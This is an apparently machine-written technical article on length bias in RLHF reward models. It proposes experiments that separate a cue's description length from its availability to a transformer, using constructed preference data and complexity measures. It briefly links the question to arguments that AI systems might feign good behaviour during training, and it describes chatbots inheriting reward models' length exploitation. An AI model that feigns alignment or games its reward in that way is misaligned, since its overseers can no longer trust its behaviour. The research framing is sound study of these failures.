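# Experiments that separate a feature's availability from its description length in reward models

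## Reward models, length bias and two explanations for it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Chatbot developers train it on comparisons that people or other AI systems have made between responses. They then use its scores to train a language model, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The scores stand in for human judgements, which would be too slow and expensive to collect for every response. Because training pushes the language model towards whatever scores highly, the chatbot tends to pick up the reward model's faults.

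One such fault is length bias, where a reward model gives longer responses higher scores than their quality warrants. Many reward models do this. One explanation is that training may favour short rules, and "longer is better" is a very short rule. Another is that training may favour whatever the network can easily read from its own internal state, and a transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) can easily read the length of a text this way. These are different claims about what neural networks learn, although they sound alike and authors often conflate them. A suitable experiment could distinguish them.

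### How a reward model learns from preference pairs

The training data consist of preference pairs: a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks the one the judge preferred. Nobody supplies scores. The network has to find scores that account for the labels, and the link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it in two steps. Each item has a positive strength, and the probability that item a beats item b is a's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the item's score, then gives

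P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point raises the leader's probability to about 0.73, and a lead of two points to about 0.88. Only the gap counts, so adding ten to every score changes nothing.

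Training minimises the average of a loss,

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

The loss on a pair is about 0.13 if the preferred response scores two points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Reward models are usually trained for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting. The formula has no term for correctness, helpfulness or length. Any property of a response that helps predict the label, called a *cue*, will lower the loss.

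The network normally starts as a language model, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes for each token a hidden state, a long list of numbers from which it predicts the next token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes replacing the layer that makes those predictions with one that outputs a single number, the score. This is still the common design. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, write the score as r = w·h + b, where h is a hidden state, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant that cancels when two scores are compared.

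The h in that formula is usually the hidden state of the last token, often an end-of-text marker. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe discards the outputs at all other tokens, both in training and in use. Everything the score reflects must therefore be in that one vector. The last token is a natural choice because a token in these models can draw only on what precedes it, so only the last one can draw on the whole response. But the last token's position in the sequence is also the length of the prompt plus the length of the response, so the score is computed where length would be easiest to find.

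### The evidence that reward models track length

In an early study, *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained reward models on three preference datasets. They compared how often the longer response won in the data with how closely the trained model's scores followed length, measured as the correlation between score and length within sets of eight responses to the same prompt. They also balanced the data by dropping pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each size of length difference, then retrained each model on the balanced data.

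| Dataset | Source of labels | Longer response wins | Reward model's accuracy | Reward–length correlation | Correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | Upvotes on a technical forum | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | Automatic generation | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The data favored longer responses only slightly, but the model's scores correlated strongly with length. This need not be an error by the network. Suppose a learner can see only which response in a pair is longer, and the longer one wins 60% of the time. The loss is lowest when the longer response leads by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, in every pair. The scores then follow length perfectly, even though the learner has made the best possible use of weak information. The WebGPT labels were hard to predict from anything, so a high correlation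 there is less surprising than it first appears.

The RLCD row is harder to explain away, because the correlation barely changed even though length no longer predicted the label in the balanced data. Other properties that go along with length, such as the amount of detail, could still explain this, because balancing leaves them in place and a model that rewards detail will tend to reward long responses.

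Singhal and colleagues also tracked individual pairs through training. The model mostly became confident on pairs where the longer response had won, and in most of its confident mistakes it wrongly preferred the longer response. They took this to mean that a small set of "easy" examples may dominate what the model learns. The bias also affected downstream training. When they rewarded a language model for length alone, its responses beat those of the starting model in 56% of simulated comparisons on WebGPT, compared with 58% when they used the learned reward.

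Later work found the same pattern more widely. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimated how much of each score length alone could account for and subtracted it, which raised accuracy on a standard benchmark by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, split their test pairs by which response was longer. An ordinary reward model picked the preferred response 80% of the time when it was the longer one and 59% when it was the shorter. The figures were almost identical for models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, so the bias did not shrink with size over that range.

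The evidence as of 2026 is more mixed. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on a widely used open dataset and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents each answer in a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting. The model chose the correct answer 87.6% of the time when that answer had the richer style, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4%, which is worse than chance, when the wrong answer had the richer style. Liu and colleagues assembled pairs in which people had rejected the longer or more heavily formatted response, and five published reward models gave the human-preferred response the higher score in only 20% to 51% of them. Both tests vary formatting together with length, so neither isolates the effect of length.

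Other recent results show a weaker length bias. *PIKA* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.31 between reward and length over 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each. The longest candidate received the highest reward for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports a length bias in all five reward models tested, but several newer models penalised verbosity, whereas an older one rewarded it.

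Neither explanation can account for the direction of the bias, because "shorter is better" is as brief a rule as "longer is better" and requires reading the same quantity. The direction presumably comes from the data. The two explanations might account for why reward models rely on length, in either direction, more than the data justify.

### Description length and availability

Much of the vocabulary needed to state the explanations properly comes from *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023), a study of which features neural networks use.

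- *Predictivity* is how often a cue agrees with the preference label in the training data. If the longer response wins in 60% of pairs, length has a predictivity of 60%.
- *Availability* is how easily a given network can extract a cue and use it, apart from how predictive the cue is. It depends on the network as well as on the text.
- *Decodability* is how accurately a separate, usually simple, classifier can recover the cue from a hidden state. It is one part of availability that researchers can measure directly. A cue can be decodable and still go unused.
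- *Reliance* is how much a trained reward model's scores depend on the cue. *Excess reliance* is the part that goes beyond what an ideal statistical learner would show on the same data, like the learner with the 0.41-point lead above.

Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data with two cues, each of which matched the label 90% of the time, and made one cue more available by giving it a larger magnitude in the input. Networks relied more on the more available cue. When the difference in magnitude was large enough, they relied on it even when it was the less predictive of the two. These were small networks trained on synthetic data, but an image classifier showed the same tendency. Whether it carries over to how a reward model treats length is an open question.

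The rival explanation rests on *description length*, the number of bits in the shortest statement of a rule in some chosen language. A program that scores a response by counting its tokens fits on one line, but nobody can write a program of reasonable size that scores a response by whether it is true and useful. If training favours rules with short descriptions, it should favour scoring by length, however the network stores length internally.

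The literature does not always separate the two explanations. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes verbosity bias to length being "easier to represent" in a single score than conciseness, a phrase that fits either explanation. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) is more careful and measures a feature's difficulty by the number of examples a network needs to learn it, rather than by the length of the shortest program that computes it. Wang and colleagues describe the bias as a property of both the training data and the learning process. Both explanations concern the learning process, specifically why it settles on length so readily when length is somewhat predictive in the training data.

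Ordinary preference data cannot distinguish the two explanations. In a constructed example, a prompt asks how to remove a rust stain from a cotton shirt. One response uses 180 tokens to explain how to use lemon juice, salt and sunlight, while the other has 60 tokens and mentions only lemon juice. The judge prefers the longer one. A reward model is trained on 10,000 such pairs, of which the longer response wins 6,000, and it then gives high scores to long responses even when the extra text is padding. The description-length explanation is that the network found the shortest rule with any predictive value. The availability explanation is that it found the cue that was easiest to read from the last hidden state. Both fit the result, because length is predictive, short to describe and easy to read from the hidden state.

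Comparing length with a cue that is short to state but hard to read could separate the two explanations. "Prefer the response whose third word comes later in the alphabet" is scarcely longer than "prefer the longer response", yet the last token's hidden state is unlikely to encode the answer. Comparing length with correctness doesn't help, because correctness is both long to state and hard to read, so both explanations predict that length would win. Speed of learning doesn't help either. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues) reports that models pick up explicit length instructions quickly, but both explanations predict this too. The alphabetical cue predicts nothing in ordinary data, so its absence from trained reward models doesn't support either explanation. This difficulty is general, because many different reward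 functions fit the same preference data, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out.

The answer matters for a larger argument in AI safety about whether training favours models with simple rules or simple goals. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, questions whether a bias towards simplicity that exists because real-world patterns tend to be simple would extend to a model's goals. If availability turned out to explain length bias, the bias would be a much weaker example of training favouring short descriptions, and a goal's short description would be weaker evidence that training is likely to produce that goal.

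### The steps of the experiment

No published study appears to have run the whole of the following design on a reward model, although researchers have carried out several of its parts separately. In order, the experimenter would:

1. State the two hypotheses so that they disagree. If description length drives the bias, reliance on length should stay roughly constant when length becomes harder to read. If availability drives it, reliance should fall.
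2. Build preference pairs in which length agrees with the label at a fixed, known rate, and settle how to measure a trained model's reliance on length.
3. Measure how available length is to the network before reward training begins, starting with its decodability from the hidden state that the head will score.
4. Change that availability while leaving the labels and the predictivity of length alone, for instance by altering the network's information about token positions or the choice of hidden state to score.
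5. Add matched cues, which have the same predictivity as length and about the same description length but are harder to read, and train on those as well.
6. Compare the pattern of reliance across all these conditions with what each hypothesis predicted, allowing for the possibility that both contribute.

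## The complexity measures under test and what each predicts

Researchers who report that neural networks favour simple rules define "simple" in different ways. They may mean the length of a program for the rule, the probability that a network with random parameters computes it, the number of parameters needed to fit it, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, or the speed at which a network learns it. Some of these measures depend only on the rule and the text, while others also depend on the network and change when an experimenter makes the text's length harder for the network to read. The experiment can only test measures that differ in this respect, so each needs an exact definition.

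### Program length

The standard formal version of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints a given string and then halts:

K(x) = min { length of p : program p outputs x }.

A string of ten thousand ones has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. A record of ten thousand coin tosses almost always has a complexity close to its length. *On Empirical Entropy* (2011) defines K(x|y) as the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as auxiliary information. For a rule such as "longer is better", x is the list of the rule's verdicts on a set of response pairs, and y is the text of those responses.

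The value depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, prove this with a compiler, a program that translates one language into another. Take the shortest Java program that prints x and put a Java compiler written in LISP in front of it. The result is a LISP program that prints x, so the LISP complexity exceeds the Java complexity by at most the length of the compiler. The same argument works in reverse, which gives the invariance theorem:

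|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C,

where C depends on the two languages but not on x. For long enough strings the constant hardly matters. For short ones it can swamp everything else, and Grünwald and Vitányi warn that a statement giving the complexity of one string as a particular number is "not very meaningful". Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, so researchers work with approximations, often the size of the output of a compression program.

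Preference rules are short enough for the constant to matter. As a constructed example, let a and b be two responses stored as Python strings. The expression `len(a)>len(b)` tests whether a has more characters than b. It is 13 characters long, or 104 bits at eight bits per character. A rule that compares the third word of each response, `a.split()[2]>b.split()[2]`, takes 25 characters, or 200 bits. A compiler takes many thousands of bits, so the theorem does not rule out a language in which the second rule is the shorter one. It seems reasonable to treat the two rules as about equally short.

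To get from program length to a prediction about learning, one needs an account of how a learner trades brevity against accuracy. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the minimum description length principle, which treats a learner as a compressor of its training labels. The learner picks the rule with the lowest total cost:

total cost = L(rule) + sum over examples of −log₂ P(label | input, rule).

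The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and the second is the number needed to transmit the labels given the rule. Only the second term grows with the amount of data, so the learner moves from simple rules to more predictive ones as the dataset grows.

If each of the two Python rules agrees with the label 60% of the time, using either one reduces the bits needed to encode a label from 1 to about 0.971. At 0.029 bits saved per pair, the length rule offsets its own 104 bits after about 3,600 pairs and the third-word rule offsets its 200 bits after about 6,900, ignoring the few bits needed to state how much weight each rule should get. If the two cues err independently, the 96-bit difference would make an ideal compressor use length alone only between those two dataset sizes, and with 10,000 pairs it would use both. If reward models trained on far more data still rely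 on length and ignore an equally predictive third-word cue, program length is unlikely to be the reason.

### Probability under random parameters

Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters step by step to lower the loss, does not search through programs. It is therefore not obvious why it should favour short ones. The best-developed argument goes through random parameters. Each setting of a network's parameters computes some function f, and many settings compute the same one. Let P(f) be the probability that a random setting computes f. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied a bound from algorithmic information theory to this quantity:

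P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)+b).

Here K(f) is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. If a equals 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound on the function's probability.

They checked the bound on a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. Seven bits allow 128 inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions. They counted how often each function appeared in samples of up to ten billion random parameter settings. All the high-probability functions had low complexity, measured by how far a Lempel–Ziv compressor could shorten the list of 128 outputs. They estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

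The bound is only an upper limit on a function's probability, so a function can have a short description and still be rare. Suppose an experimenter removes the position information from which a transformer reads length. The complexity of "longer is better" stays the same. The constants a and b may change, but they change for every function alike, so the bound gives no reason to expect the model to rely less on length in particular. The probability that random parameters produce a network that scores by length would presumably fall, however, and that does give a reason to expect it.

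*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that this bias towards simple functions affects trained networks. Earlier studies could not vary the strength of the bias, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success. Mingard and colleagues used networks with the tanh activation function, in which the bias weakens as the initial weights are drawn from a wider distribution. They trained the networks to zero error on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, then tested them on the other 64. Networks with the weaker bias did much worse when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

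Their explanation is that the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so a learner will mostly find complex functions unless the probability of each one falls about as fast as 2^(−K). The two effects nearly cancelled when the initial weights had a standard deviation of 1, but not when it was 8, although the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average one. An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), also reports that random sampling predicts fairly well which functions gradient descent finds, and that networks trained on two standard image datasets behaved similarly.

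This is good evidence that something like description length shapes what networks learn, but it does not bear directly on length bias, for two reasons. First, the seven input bits all reach the network in the same way, so no cue is much easier to read than another, and the availability and description-length explanations can't differ much in their predictions. Second, probabilities computed over random weights may not carry over to a reward model, which starts from pretrained weights.

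### How architecture sets the preferred complexity

The bias towards simple functions is also less universal than the bound might suggest. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting functions in three ways. One was compressibility. Another was the average frequency in a Fourier decomposition, which expresses a function as a sum of waves:

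C(f) = Σ k·f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k),

where f̃(k) is the size of the component with frequency k. The third replaced waves with polynomials of increasing order. The three measures agreed closely. Each architecture had a characteristic level of complexity, and it was not always low. ReLU activations, layer normalisation and residual connections lowered it, while depth, large weights and multiplicative interactions (which include attention) raised it. Width made no difference. Untrained copies of the language model GPT-2 produced fairly compressible sequences of tokens, but the sequences became more complex when the activation function was changed to tanh or sine.

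Teney and colleagues also tested how this affects shortcuts. They trained small networks on images of handwritten digits placed next to a band of colour, where both the digit and the colour predicted the label. They adjusted the complexity the networks were biased toward by changing a multiplier in front of each activation function. For tanh, Gaussian and sine activations, networks with a small multiplier learned the colour more easily, and accuracy on the digit was highest at an intermediate setting. The networks' reliance on the cues changed even though the data and the descriptions of both cues stayed the same, so a short description is not enough to make a network adopt a cue.

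The result also complicates the experiment's design. A change meant to hide length from a transformer might alter its preferred complexity in general, which could itself reduce reliance on length. An experimenter can check for this by measuring whether reliance on cues unrelated to position also falls.

### Parameters needed to fit a cue

The study closest to the proposed experiment is *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), in which Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained image classifiers on data where several cues predicted the label equally well. In their main dataset, simple objects on a black background vary in colour, scale, shape and orientation. These properties always changed together in the training images, so a network could classify every image correctly from any one of them. The test images combined the properties differently. If small objects, triangles and blue objects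 had each gone with a different label in training, the label the network gave a small blue triangle would show which cue it used.

A plain feedforward network, a convolutional network called ResNet20 and a vision transformer all relied much more on colour than on the other cues. On the conflicting test images, the feedforward network and the transformer followed colour almost perfectly and matched the other cues only at the chance rate of one in three. ResNet20 followed colour less closely and also used scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour was left out, scale became the dominant cue. The pattern held over ten random initialisations. On photographs of faces, the networks tended to use ethnicity before gender, and gender before age.

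Scimeca and colleagues explained the ranking by the Kolmogorov complexity of the cues. They defined the complexity of a cue as that of the simplest model that can reproduce its labels:

K(cue) = min { K(f) : the loss of f on the cue's labels is below δ },

where δ is a small tolerance. Since K(f) is uncomputable, they replaced it with a parameter count. They trained versions of ResNet20 with different widths and recorded how many parameters were needed to bring the training error below 1%.

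| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

No network they tried could fully memorise the orientation labels. The ranking of cues by complexity matches the networks' order of preference, and they concluded that networks favour cues with short descriptions, citing the random-parameter bound as the mechanism. They also started training near solutions that each relied on one cue, and found that networks were hardest to move away from colour solutions. Networks that started some distance from a shape, scale or orientation solution tended to end up using colour.

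The preference is well established, but the explanation is weaker, because the parameter counts come from convolutional networks, one of the families whose preferences they are meant to explain. A small convolutional network can compute an object's colour by averaging pixel values, since colour is already explicit in its input. To compute orientation, it has to combine many pixels in a way that depends on the object's shape. The count for orientation is high because orientation is hard for convolutional networks to extract, which is what low availability means. A program with ordinary geometric routines might need only a few more lines for orientation than for colour. The gap between 1,200 and 273,000 parameters could therefore reflect description length, availability or both.

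Scimeca and colleagues found much the same preferences in all three architectures and attributed this to the nature of the cues. But all three networks received the same pixels, with colour equally explicit. A better test would fix the measure of description length in advance, without using the type of network under study, and then vary how the network receives the cue. If a reward-model experiment instead used a parameter count from the same type of transformer, that count would rise when response length became harder to read from the input. It would then predict the drop in reliance on response length whether availability or description length was the cause.

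### Sensitivity to small changes

Sensitivity measures how easily a small change to the input changes the output. For a function f with outputs 0 and 1 on strings of N bits,

s(x, f) = the number of positions at which flipping the bit of x changes f(x),

and the average sensitivity is the mean of s(x, f) over all 2^N strings. A function that returns the majority bit has an average sensitivity that grows like √N, since a single flip matters only when the vote is nearly tied. A function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of exactly 1. Sensitivity and description length can diverge sharply: *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) gives the example of parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even), which is very short to describe but has the highest sensitivity possible.

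Transformers appear to have a strong bias towards low sensitivity. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), transformers with random parameters mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity, more so than LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) argues that average sensitivity hides important information. It proves that a randomly initialised transformer almost surely computes a function with many low-sensitivity strings, once the inputs are long enough, and therefore classes functions that lack such strings as unlearnable. The first-bit function is one of these, because flipping the first bit always changes the output.

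In text, the nearest equivalent of flipping a bit is swapping one token for another. A swap never changes the number of tokens, so "longer is better" has a sensitivity of zero on every pair. The third-word rule is more like the first-bit function, because it depends only on one fixed position in each response. Low sensitivity to wording may therefore be another reason that reward models rely on length. The theorem concerns random initialisation and inputs of unbounded length, so it doesn't show that a pretrained model would fail to learn the third-word rule. Still, if a reward model did ignore that rule in favour of length, low sensitivity would explain the result just as well as high availability. Making length harder to read can separate the two explanations, because it lowers length's availability but leaves its sensitivity to the text at zero.

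### Learning speed

The last measure is how quickly gradient descent picks up a cue, in training steps or in examples. A constructed case shows how this depends on readability. Suppose the hidden states differ by +c along one direction when the first response is longer and by −c when it is shorter, so that c is the strength with which the network records length. Only the scoring weight w on that direction is trained, starting from zero. The longer response then leads by g = w·c points. If it wins a share p of the pairs, the Bradley–Terry loss makes the lead grow at an initial rate of

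dg/dt = η·c²·(p − ½),

where η is the learning rate. One factor of c arises because the gradient on w is proportional to c, and the other because w is multiplied by c in the score. Halving the strength of the signal therefore makes learning four times slower at the start.

The lead stops growing at log(p/(1 − p)) whatever the value of c, which is the ideal learner's 0.41 points when p is 0.6. In this simple case, readability affects how fast the model comes to rely on length, but not how much it relies on length in the end. The speed could still matter a lot with only one pass over the data. An experimenter who finds reduced reliance after one pass should also train for longer to see whether the gap closes. In a real reward model, the hidden states also change during training, and the network may learn to record length more strongly.

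Learning speed is closely related to description length. *What they do when in doubt* (2020), a study of how language networks generalise from ambiguous data, measures description length by sending the labels in small blocks and retraining the learner after each one. A learner that finds the regularity after few examples needs fewer bits for the remaining labels. Marty and colleagues similarly estimate a rule's description length from a network's learning curve, and note that it depends on the prior knowledge built into the learning algorithm. In their experiments on coloured digits, networks switched cues as the amount of data grew, much as the theory predicted. But the description length they used was specific to the learner, so the result doesn't favour program length on the raw text.

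### Description measured from the text or from the network

Availability can be written as a description length, although it is usually presented as a rival to it. Let x be the list of lengths of a set of responses, and let K(x | texts) be the length of the shortest program that computes x from the texts. K(x | texts) is small because a short program can count the tokens. K(x | hidden states) is the length of the shortest program that recovers x from the network's internal state. If one direction in the hidden state records length, a short program can read it off. The experiment therefore compares a description that starts from the text with one that starts from the network's representation of it.

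The second quantity is useful only if the decoder is restricted. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so if the hidden states retain enough information, a program could reconstruct the text from them and then count. A scoring head that computes one weighted sum cannot do that. Researchers therefore limit the decoder to a simple classifier and measure *code length*, the number of bits needed to transmit the cue's values to someone who already has the hidden states. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) uses code length to capture both the effort of extracting a feature and the accuracy achieved. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) takes a low value as a sign that a feature is easy to extract.

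Sensitivity can also be defined relative to a network. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* describes fine-tuning as putting a low-sensitivity classifier on top of a high-sensitivity pretrained model. A rule that is very sensitive to the text can therefore be an easy, low-sensitivity function of the hidden state.

Some evidence favours measuring description length from the network. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which image models, given two equally predictive features, typically came to represent the one that was easier to decode before training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar tendency in language models, and also measures extractability as a description length. Neither study varied the description length from the network while holding the description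 length from the text fixed, which the proposed experiment does. The invariance theorem cannot settle the question in advance, because each network amounts to a different description language and the theorem's constant may be larger than the descriptions of the rules being compared.

The table gives predictions for an experiment that makes length harder to read without changing the texts, the labels or the predictivity of length. Each row assumes that its measure drives reliance.

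| Measure | Does its value for "longer is better" change? | Predicted reliance on length |
|---|---|---|
| Program length, given the text | No | Unchanged |
| Random-parameter bound, with K taken from the text | No, apart from constants shared by all functions | No drop specific to length |
| Actual probability under random parameters | Yes, it should fall | Falls |
| Parameters needed, estimated with the same network family | Yes, it rises | Falls |
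| Parameters needed, estimated with a fixed outside family | No | Unchanged |
| Sensitivity to changes in the text | No, it stays at zero | Unchanged |
| Learning speed under gradient descent | Yes, learning slows | Falls after one pass, but may recover with longer training |
| Code length, given the hidden states | Yes, it rises | Falls |

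## Building the preference data and measuring reliance on length

The predictions in the table hold only if length predicts the label equally well in every condition. Natural preference data offer little control over this because longer responses tend to contain more information, so length and quality rise together by an unknown amount. The experimenter therefore has to build the pairs and decide in advance how often the label agrees with length and how often it agrees with quality.

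### A training set with known correlations

The following constructed example has a training set of 10,000 preference pairs. In each pair, one response is better and one is longer, and they may be the same response. The label favors the better response in 80% of pairs and the longer one in 65%. Given the label, these two agreements are independent, so their rates multiply.

| | Preferred response is longer | Preferred response is shorter |
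|---|---|---|
| Preferred response is better | 5,200 | 2,800 |
| Preferred response is worse | 1,300 | 700 |

Quality should be something the experimenter can check, such as whether the advice is correct. For the question about the rust stain, the experimenter would write a short and a long response recommending lemon juice and salt, and a short and a long response recommending chlorine bleach, which can set the stain. The better response is longer in 5,900 pairs and shorter in 4,100. The experimenter then assigns the labels at random within each group, so that the better response is labeled as preferred in 5,200 pairs of the first group and 2,800 of the second. Any other property of the texts can then predict the label only if it correlates with quality or length.

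Researchers have planted cues at fixed rates before. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes adding a stock opening phrase to preferred responses with probability 0.8 and to rejected ones with probability 0.2. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) set the rate of a misleading correlation at 10% or 90% and compared three training methods. Rates per response are easy to confuse with rates per pair. The stock phrase appears only in the preferred response in 64% of pairs and only in the rejected response in 4%. When just one response has the phrase, that response is therefore the preferred one 94% of the time, not 80%.

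### The ideal weights and excess reliance

An ideal learner starts with even odds, since neither response in a pair has an advantage before anyone looks at them. Learning that response a is the better one multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Learning that it is the longer one multiplies them by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. The two factors can simply be multiplied because the agreements are independent given the label. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum, which is the ideal lead of a over b:

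r(a) − r(b) = ±ln 4 ± ln(0.65/0.35) = ±1.386 ± 0.619.

Each sign is positive if the cue favours a and negative if it favours b. When the better response is also longer, it should lead by 2.005 points and win 88.1% of the time, which matches the 5,200 out of 5,900 in the data. When the better response is shorter, it should lead by 0.767 points and win 68.3% of the time, which matches the 2,800 out of 4,100.

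A reward model can reach these leads only if the data contain just two lengths, or two narrow bands of length. The model scores each response separately, so with three lengths, if medium leads short by 0.619 and long leads medium by 0.619, long leads short by 1.238 instead of the required 0.619. With two bands, say 50–70 and 170–190 tokens, the ideal scores are 0 for a short, worse response; 0.619 for a long, worse one; 1.386 for a short, better one; and 2.005 for a long, better one.

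For this training set, *excess reliance* on length is the average lead that a trained model gives the longer of two equally good responses, minus 0.619. A model whose average lead is 1.0 has an excess reliance of about 0.38, and a model that ignores length has one of −0.619. The experimenter should also report the length lead divided by the quality lead, which is 0.447 for the ideal learner. Training too briefly may make all of a model's leads too small, and overfitting may make them all too large, but neither affects this ratio as long as both leads change in proportion.

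Reward models measure quality imperfectly, and in natural data they could use length as a stand-in for the quality they fail to capture. Because length and quality are independent given the label in this dataset, the ideal weight on length stays at 0.619 however poorly the model measures quality, provided its errors are unrelated to length.

Ranking accuracy cannot measure excess reliance on length in this design. The ideal learner always ranks the better response first, because its weight on quality (1.386) exceeds its weight on length (0.619), so it agrees with 80% of the labels. A learner that ignored length would produce the same rankings and also agree with 80%, though its probabilities would be less accurate.

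Some reliance on an irrelevant feature can be expected even with unlimited data, so zero would be the wrong benchmark. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proves this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model but with a loss of the same form. The best solution generally gives an irrelevant feature some weight if the feature differs on average between preferred and rejected responses, or if it correlates with a feature that does matter. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a summary of the work, reports that a neural network's accuracy on data with the correlations reversed stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. This kind of reliance comes from the data, and neither explanation of length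 bias is needed to account for it.

The formula assumes that score differences are small. On the constructed set, it gives length a weight of about 0.40, whereas the exact weight is 0.619, so the exact weight is the better benchmark. If the experimenter fills the four cells in exact proportion to their probabilities, the best fit to the sample has the ideal weights. If pairs are instead drawn at random with those probabilities, the best-fitting length weight varies by about 0.03 from one sample to the next.

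### Correlation in the text and correlation the network can read

Holding the correlation in the text constant does not hold constant the correlation that the network can use. This is the main trap in the design. Suppose that a change meant to make length harder to read adds noise, as random position offsets can. Afterwards, even the best possible reader of the network's hidden states gets the order of the two lengths right in only 60% of pairs. The readable order agrees with the label either when it is right and the longer response won, or when it is wrong and the shorter response won:

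0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.53.

The ideal weight on the readable order is now ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.120. The measured reliance falls even further, because the experimenter sorts test pairs by their true lengths and the readable order is wrong in 40% of them. The longer response therefore scores higher by an average of only 0.120 × (0.60 − 0.40), or 0.024.

| Pairs in which the length order is readable correctly | Readable order agrees with the label | Ideal weight on the readable order | Average lead of the truly longer response |
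|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65% | 0.619 | 0.619 |
| 90% | 62% | 0.490 | 0.392 |
| 80% | 59% | 0.364 | 0.218 |
| 70% | 56% | 0.241 | 0.096 |
| 60% | 53% | 0.120 | 0.024 |

An error rate of 10% cuts the ideal learner's lead by more than a third. Every hypothesis predicts this drop, so it is not evidence for an effect of availability. For a learner that favours short descriptions, the rule `len(a)>len(b)` takes 104 bits to describe. Used alone, it saves about 0.066 bits per pair when length is fully readable, so it offsets those 104 bits after some 1,600 pairs. With 60% readability it saves only 0.0026 bits per pair and needs about 40,000 pairs, four times the size of the training set. A pure description-length learner would therefore stop using length as well.

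A sound manipulation makes length harder to extract without destroying the information. Storing every length in a fixed code would do this, because a reader that learned the code could recover each length exactly, but replacing some lengths with random numbers would destroy information. After a sound manipulation, a powerful reader with plenty of training data should still recover the order of the lengths in nearly every pair, while a simple reader needs more examples or more computation than before. A low score from a simple reader doesn't show whether the information was lost or only became harder to extract. If some was lost, the experimenter can estimate the best reader's accuracy and measure excess reliance against the matching row of the table instead of against 0.619. This is a fallback, because the best trained reader may not be the best possible.

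### Three kinds of test pair

To measure the length weight and the quality weight separately, the experimenter needs test pairs that natural data rarely supply.

| Test pair | What it measures | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Same content, different lengths | Weight on length | Longer response leads by 0.619 |
| Same length, different quality | Weight on quality | Better response leads by 1.386 |
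| Longer response is worse | Which cue wins when they conflict | Better response leads by 0.767 |

A model that prefers the longer, worse response weights length more heavily than quality, which the ideal learner never does. The same-length pairs test whether the model can still judge quality. If a manipulation damages the network so badly that it can't, its reliance on length may fall too, but that fall would not be evidence about availability.

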